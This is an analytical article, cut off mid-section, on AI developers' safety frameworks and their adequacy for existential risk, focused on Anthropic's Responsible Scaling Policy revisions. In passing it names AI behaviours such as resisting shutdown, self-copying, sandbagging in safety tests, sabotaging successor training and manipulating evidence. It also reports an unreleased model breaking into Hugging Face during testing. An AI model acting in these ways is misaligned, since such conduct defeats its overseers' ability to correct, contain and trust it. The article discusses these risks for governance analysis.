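# AI company safety frameworks and planning for existential risk

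## What safety frameworks promise and what a plan for existential risk would need

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and states which protections it will put in place once a model has those abilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, although California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

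In 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The frameworks contain the companies' most specific public promises about severe risks. They could do the narrower job the companies gave them well without adding up to a plan for preventing extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

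METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year, and OpenAI published a draft in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a published framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Six companies that had made the Seoul promise, including Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China, had not yet published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), four had no framework in mid-2026: Mistral and the Chinese companies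 Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The frameworks cover different subjects and change often. Cohere's framework focuses more on malware and unlawful discrimination than on catastrophes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026.

### From threat to decision

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company will either have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Biological weapons are a good example because eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover them.

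The developer begins with a threat model, a description of how its AI model could lead to a particular harm. For example, someone with a little scientific training who wants to make and release a pathogen might get the practical knowledge they lack from the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a threat must meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

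Biological weapons meet all five, but several abilities that matter for loss of control do not. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. The abilities include copying itself and resisting shutdown, underperforming on purpose in safety tests, and undermining its own safeguards. OpenAI puts these in a separate group of "Research Categories", for which it sets no thresholds. It says they either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or do no direct harm by themselves. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to test in the near term, but it means that the best-developed part of the framework covers the threats that are easiest to measure.

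Next the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology. A model is "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help must let them do more than they could have with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can, once connected to laboratory equipment, engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

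Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the upper one if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and could produce a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In 2025 Anthropic had set the upper threshold at substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons program. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for novel weapons among those the company has since updated. The thresholds are verbal descriptions without numbers, so someone has to judge whether a given model fits them.

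Testing supplies the evidence for that judgment. Testers can't run the decisive experiment of letting amateurs try to build a weapon, so they use proxies. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well it automated work on acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research. Testers also try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, because a poor prompt or a trained habit of refusing can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to satisfy new laws, says that OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also says that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on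 them does not prove that it has. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on how cautious the developer is. OpenAI's July 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, covers a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI classed the model as High in biology and switched on the safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Applied this way, the commitment takes effect when a developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, which is much stricter than waiting for proof that it is above.

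The safeguards have to block two routes to the weapon. An attacker can use the product, or can steal the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) and run a copy without restrictions. OpenAI therefore requires both security controls around the weights and protections against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High level. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also has exemptions for trusted users, such as researchers, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

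Developers also have to test the safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run against its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and it measures how well the system finds jailbreaks. It is harder to know how many jailbreaks remain, and the company declines to guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

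The last step is deciding whether to train the model further, use it inside the company or release it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to the danger from other developers' systems. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may not release a model rated High in biology until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the Critical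 threshold in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category.

These decisions do sometimes require a developer to make sacrifices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release, and reports that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

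METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for stopping deployment and eight set conditions for stopping development. Several companies have since loosened theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers, found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Companies promise in their frameworks to keep risk at an acceptable level, but METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable.

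### How large a harm

The texts also differ in the size of harm they cover. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 has similar figures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models over catastrophic risks*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which has a much higher threshold. Anthropic's own framework gives no figure. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and gives existential threats as an example.

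In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Everyone could survive such a loss, for example if civilization collapsed and never recovered, or if AI systems that nobody could correct took over the decisions that shape the future.

| Text | Term | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
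| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No figure; the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems |
| Bostrom's definition | Existential risk | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects |

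With about eight billion people alive, extinction would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as the smallest loss of life that SB 53 counts, and on the order of a million times as many as OpenAI's "thousands". These figures are minimums, and extinction exceeds all of them. The definition of catastrophic risk in OpenAI's 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, explicitly "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". The definition in the 2025 version doesn't mention existential risk, but it doesn't exclude extinction.

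The floor still shapes the work, because it determines which cases a developer studies and what it regards as success. A safeguard that reduces the number of people able to make a known pathogen does a lot to prevent an attack that would kill thousands, but it may do little about the rarer and stranger events that could cause extinction. Extinction is also irreversible. OpenAI's procedures for safety incidents include finding the root cause and, where needed, holding a retrospective to prevent a repetition. Aviation and medicine became safer this way, but the method depends on people surviving to investigate. SB 53's single-incident criterion also fits an attack better than a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, which might not result from any single event.

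OpenAI now uses two of these floors. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices line up with California's law and European rules, sets the floor at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI still relies on its Preparedness Framework for the risks it regards as most serious, and notes that this framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Those definitions may soon change again, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

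Anthropic's footnote comes closest to the philosophers' concept, and one of the company's thresholds goes further. It applies to AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly make a global catastrophe much more likely later on, in a way that nobody could undo. This describes damage to humanity's future prospects before anyone has died. Naming a risk brings it within the framework's scope, but the measures must still be enough to contain it.

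### What a plan would have to contain

The AI Safety Index gives the most concrete list of what an adequate plan for existential risk would contain. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. The industry does worst on existential safety. One indicator is whether a company has published a detailed and credible strategy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability across most tasks, and of superintelligence, which would exceed it. The strategy should have three parts.

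One is a technical plan for making AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment) and for containing them if they do not (control). The institute wants research agendas that are "highly likely" to solve the core problems soon, because the companies expect to reach AGI quickly. A company should also be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and reliably prevent it from escaping human control, and it should have decided in advance how to handle serious warning signs.

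Another part covers the transition, the period in which AI comes to match or exceed people in critical fields. For this period, a company should state clear criteria for halting development or deployment. It should also have a roadmap for defending its systems against terrorists and well-resourced states, and complete the defenses before it builds the systems that would need them.

The remaining part is governance if alignment succeeds, because somebody will then control an extraordinarily powerful system. The institute asks how the company would govern that system or hand control to society, and which protocols would stop insiders from using it to seize political power. It also asks how the company would prevent an extreme concentration of power and distribute the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

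The institute also looks for plans that give upper bounds on the probability that alignment or control fails. It found no such public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

This is a demanding standard, and parts of it are open to dispute. Mass unemployment would be a grave problem but not an existential one. It is also odd to expect a private company to settle how society will govern superintelligence. The institute does not count documents that mainly make recommendations to governments, so a developer that sincerely thought governments should decide would get little credit on this indicator for saying so. The core of the list is harder to reject. A company that expects to build systems more capable than people needs some account of how people will keep control of them, when it would stop, and who would be in charge if it succeeded.

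The biological example does little to meet that need, because it is meant to stop a person from misusing a model that otherwise behaves as its developer intends. Other parts of the frameworks come closer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes tiers of loss of control, though the company calls most of them exploratory. Anthropic recommends that at an advanced stage the industry restrict what a company's own chief executive can do with its models, which bears directly on seizures of power. It presents this as advice for the whole industry and does not commit to following all such advice on its own. It also describes its framework as only one part of its approach to safety.

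### Where a framework can fall short of a plan

Thresholds apply to individual models, but existential risk may build up over a whole course of development. Each model can be a modest step beyond the one before, with safeguards that look adequate at the time, and the series can still end in systems that nobody can control. Anthropic has partly adapted to this by publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models together, along with some that it uses only internally.

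A developer can keep all its promises and still be unable to prevent a catastrophe that starts with a competitor. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its framework therefore lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For novel biological weapons, it recommends that the industry make models secure enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or modify them. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already applies to known weapons, over a wider range of uses. The difference between the columns roughly indicates how much protection depends on cooperation or law.

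If-then commitments also work best for threats that have already been described. OpenAI's criteria require a causal path and a way to measure the ability, and a danger that nobody has thought of has neither. Developers can miss even a familiar threat if they misjudge the model. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyberattacks were among the dangers OpenAI tracked most closely, but Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

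A release decision also has a shorter time horizon than a plan for existential risk. It concerns a particular model and the safeguards available at the time, while the plan has to hold for as long as powerful AI exists. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of longer-term goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will then make it safe. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly does not specify safeguards for the Critical level in biology, and requires development to halt until the company has worked out what would be adequate.

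## How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until the company had safeguards that kept the risk below an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. This promise came closer than any other if-then commitment to a rule that could halt a dangerous project. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, and the policy now contains public goals, regular risk reports, and commitments to delay that apply only in certain competitive situations.

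### Safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. The company described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3, so that the rules would be in place before they were needed.

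Anthropic soon had trouble following its own precise rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of some others. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold safety margin for further scaling, because its methods could not be used to make such predictions confidently. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

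Version 2.0, released in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical buffer. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards instead of a class of model, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set became necessary. The policy became stricter in one way, because Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold instead of relying on a fixed list of tests. The policy also kept the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

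Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The news site Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had released the model without defining ASL-4 as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and the current policy had none for ASL-4. Anthropic had dropped that commitment in version 2.1 of the policy, two months before the release, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels.

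In the same month as the release, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

Each of these amendments had a defensible reason. Several also removed a requirement that Anthropic had missed or was about to face, and nobody outside the company had to approve the changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, includes a changelog covering all nine.

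| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Separate capability thresholds, including the first for AI research; six months between tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; end of the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders fall outside ASL-3 security |
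| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite: industry recommendations, Roadmap, Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request external review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
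| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised research threshold; at least 200 employees, instead of nearly all, see the full Risk Reports |

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what it had hoped the policy would achieve, some of which had happened. The company had built better classifiers because it needed to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such documents.

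Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it would show the evidence to governments and other developers, and they would act too. This mostly failed, in part because the evidence was never clear. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company applied the safeguards anyway. But a developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has little evidence to persuade others, and governments had meanwhile shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

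Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 standard by itself, but higher levels might require protection against the most capable states, which one company may be unable to provide. RAND describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to meet such a standard before continuing development might have to pause indefinitely.

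Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels, which they were getting close to doing. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could also have kept its promise and accepted that it might have to stop, which was the situation the promise had been made for. It declined because of what it expected its competitors to do.

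### Two columns

Version 3 centers on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the work around them, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

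The industry column now calls for a "strong argument" from each developer that a given harm will not happen, rather than prescribing lists of controls. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can adopt better methods as they emerge, but somebody has to judge whether their arguments are strong. For now, Anthropic's own executives judge its arguments, though the company thinks third parties should ultimately do this for all leading developers.

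The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the standard it sets out for the industry varies. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself, although it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. The industry standard for automated research says a developer should be able to argue that neither its own employees nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic's own plan for that stage consists of security research projects, comprehensive records of its internal development, alignment assessments and better methods of finding jailbreaks. It does not promise that these measures will meet the industry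 standard.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if the industry column describes what it would take to keep everyone safe, then a developer that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough. Anthropic would answer that it cannot achieve an industry-wide result alone. That answer is good when the danger comes from a rival's model being stolen or carelessly handled, but weaker when it comes from the goals of Anthropic's own models, which no competitor controls.

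Anthropic has also broadened parts of the table since February. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the threshold for novel weapons only if it could help cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, provided the model can substitute for scarce expertise.

### The Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with target dates. The company grades its own progress and may change the goals, but it promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. The roadmap is meant to get departments with other priorities to work together on safety, as the prospect of reaching ASL-3 had done.

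Anthropic's record on its goals is mixed so far. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) published results from its automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had tested on eight questions from its bounty program against three generations of classifiers. In all 24 combinations the system matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. When the company set this goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it.

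Anthropic also delayed or dropped other goals. It moved the deadline for prototypes of extreme security measures from May to September so that staff could do more ordinary security work. It then reported that it had broadly met the goal, though it had not concentrated on physical security controls. It dropped data retention from the Roadmap and pursued it through other channels. In October it also retired its main alignment goal, which was to check systematically that its models follow the published constitution describing how they should behave. Regular checks of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic promised to keep the public constitution up to date while it considered what to aim for next.

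The October Roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment, the field that matters most for loss of control. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before its broadest security goal is due in July 2027.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly, it must add a separate analysis within 30 days. This matters because a model can do harm inside a company long before customers see it.

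For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk, meaning the total risk its systems pose after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. It must state whether its models have crossed the thresholds in the table and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also report where its practice has departed from the previous Risk Report. Staff draft each Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it.

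The most unusual rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, but wants to continue partly because others would impose that risk anyway. It must then compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison influenced its decision, and describe the benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

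In the section of its August 2026 report on misaligned models, Anthropic breaks its case into eight claims and attaches a likelihood in words to most of them. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it thinks its defenses would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on the first judgment, and critics can see that this is the one to challenge. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The Future of Life Institute asks, in its index, for upper bounds on the probability of failure, which phrases such as "very unlikely" do not supply.

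### When outsiders must review a report

Under version 3, external review means that an outside organization reads a nearly complete Risk Report and publishes its own assessment. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each determine that the omissions are that serious.

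The table, however, lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" among Anthropic's plans for the research threshold and doesn't mention omissions. According to a footnote, this column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. Version 3.2 partly closed the gap by letting the trust demand a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information.

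Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the executives have already approved it. The reviewers' criticism can embarrass the company, but they have no power to stop a model. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not on whether the resulting decisions were safe.

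### Three competitive situations

What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors, where Anthropic ties its conduct to three situations.

Anthropic describes a situation it calls "Anthropic in the lead", in which it has built, or is about to build, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that situation, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

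The "Competitors have strong safety measures" scenario applies when other developers have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.

Under "general upleveling", if a competitor adopts a single safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to catch up. It does not commit to delaying anything in the meantime.

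None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says this is the situation it is preparing for, and it is probably the most dangerous one, but the company has not promised any delay in it. The two commitments to delay also apply only once a model reaches the research threshold. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but could not yet automate AI research, would trigger neither.

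Anthropic also changed how it treats uncertainty, which used to count in favor of stronger safeguards and now counts in favor of going ahead. Under version 2, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was safely below a threshold. Under the appendix, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

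*Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good. In practice, the commitment lapses sooner. Anthropic has to wait only while it has a lead, and it loses that lead once it believes a competitor will soon have a comparable model.

### The argument against pausing alone

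Anthropic defends these conditions by arguing that a pause by one developer alone could increase risk. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

A pause by one developer leaves the world worse off only if it increases the risk from the others by enough to outweigh the risk it removes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18.5 percent. If one stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 14.3 percent. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each of the other three above about 6.6 percent. If the developer that stopped had a risk of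 only 1 percent, an increase from 5 to about 5.3 percent for each of the others would cancel the benefit.

The argument is therefore strongest for a developer whose models are safe, and it weakens as those models become more dangerous. Yet Anthropic wrote its rules on marginal risk for a time when systems like its own pose a high risk. If the threat is that Anthropic's model escapes human control, stopping work on that model directly removes a danger, whatever competitors do.

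The argument also assumes that rivals will continue, and that they are close enough to overtake a developer that pauses. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for two months and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this in its promise to delay when it is in the lead, so the disagreement is about long pauses and narrow leads.

It also assumes that a company must be at the front to do safety work. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place". This is partly right, since some failures may appear only in the most capable models, and governments listen more to the companies that build them. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that a company can lead by example from second place. Amodei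 says that job candidates who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice told the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took an interest in the practice. This kind of influence depends on being an attractive employer, which a company can be without having the best model.

Finally, Anthropic has to assume that pausing would not influence anyone else. Its own history gives some reason to doubt this, because its first policy led competitors to write theirs. That precedent is limited, since publishing a framework is far easier than halting a major project. But a pause might persuade governments where ambiguous test results had not, because a company that gives up revenue when it cannot show that its model is safe provides evidence that it is alarmed.

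Late in 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on its own and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei announced the delay alongside legislative proposals and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and by then had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (2026). Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

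One company can evidently withstand a short pause, at least if it is in Anthropic's position, but that tells us less about whether it could withstand a pause lasting until researchers solved a hard problem. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) also points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot check the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But competitors have little reason to match a pause they cannot verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading developers.

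### A broken promise?

Mowshowitz's main objection is about trust. He argues that people relied on the earlier policy when making important decisions, and that by abandoning it Anthropic made later agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. He also concludes that readers should treat version 3 as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

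*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defense written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, disputes how firm the promise ever was. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Anthropic benefited from that impression while it lasted, so the warning only partly excuses replacing the promise.

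Version 3 does contain commitments, although Mowshowitz writes that it has none. Anthropic must publish reports on a schedule, get approval from its board and trust in stated cases, and delay in two competitive situations. Most of these duties are to disclose information or get approval. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level, but version 3.4 allows it to continue if it publishes the finding, gives its reasons and gets the required approvals.

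The new policy nevertheless explains existential risk much better than the old one did. Earlier versions left the safeguards for the most dangerous models largely blank, and readers could assume that Anthropic would fill them in when the time came. The company now says what safeguards it thinks everyone would need for those models, admits that it cannot promise to provide them itself, and has to report how far short it falls. Governments can use that information even if it does not restrain Anthropic.

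The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, cautiously sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. GovAI's researchers value the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but note that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. They think that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They hope competitors will publish similar reports, but worry that some will use the weaker commitments as an excuse to loosen their own.

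## Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It made the announcement in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

The threshold marks the point at which AI does, or greatly speeds up, the work of AI researchers. Each generation of models could then help build a more capable one, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic worries that faster AI research could quickly bring on every other danger in the policy, leaving little time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic has never said that it expects to meet its own standard for the industry at this threshold, so reaching the threshold tested what the rewritten policy offers in place of the old promise to pause.

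### Replacement or acceleration

The threshold covers research in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it finds easier to measure and better suited to its models' current strengths. It recognizes two ways to meet the threshold.

One way to reach the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive. This had not happened by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous work.

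The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

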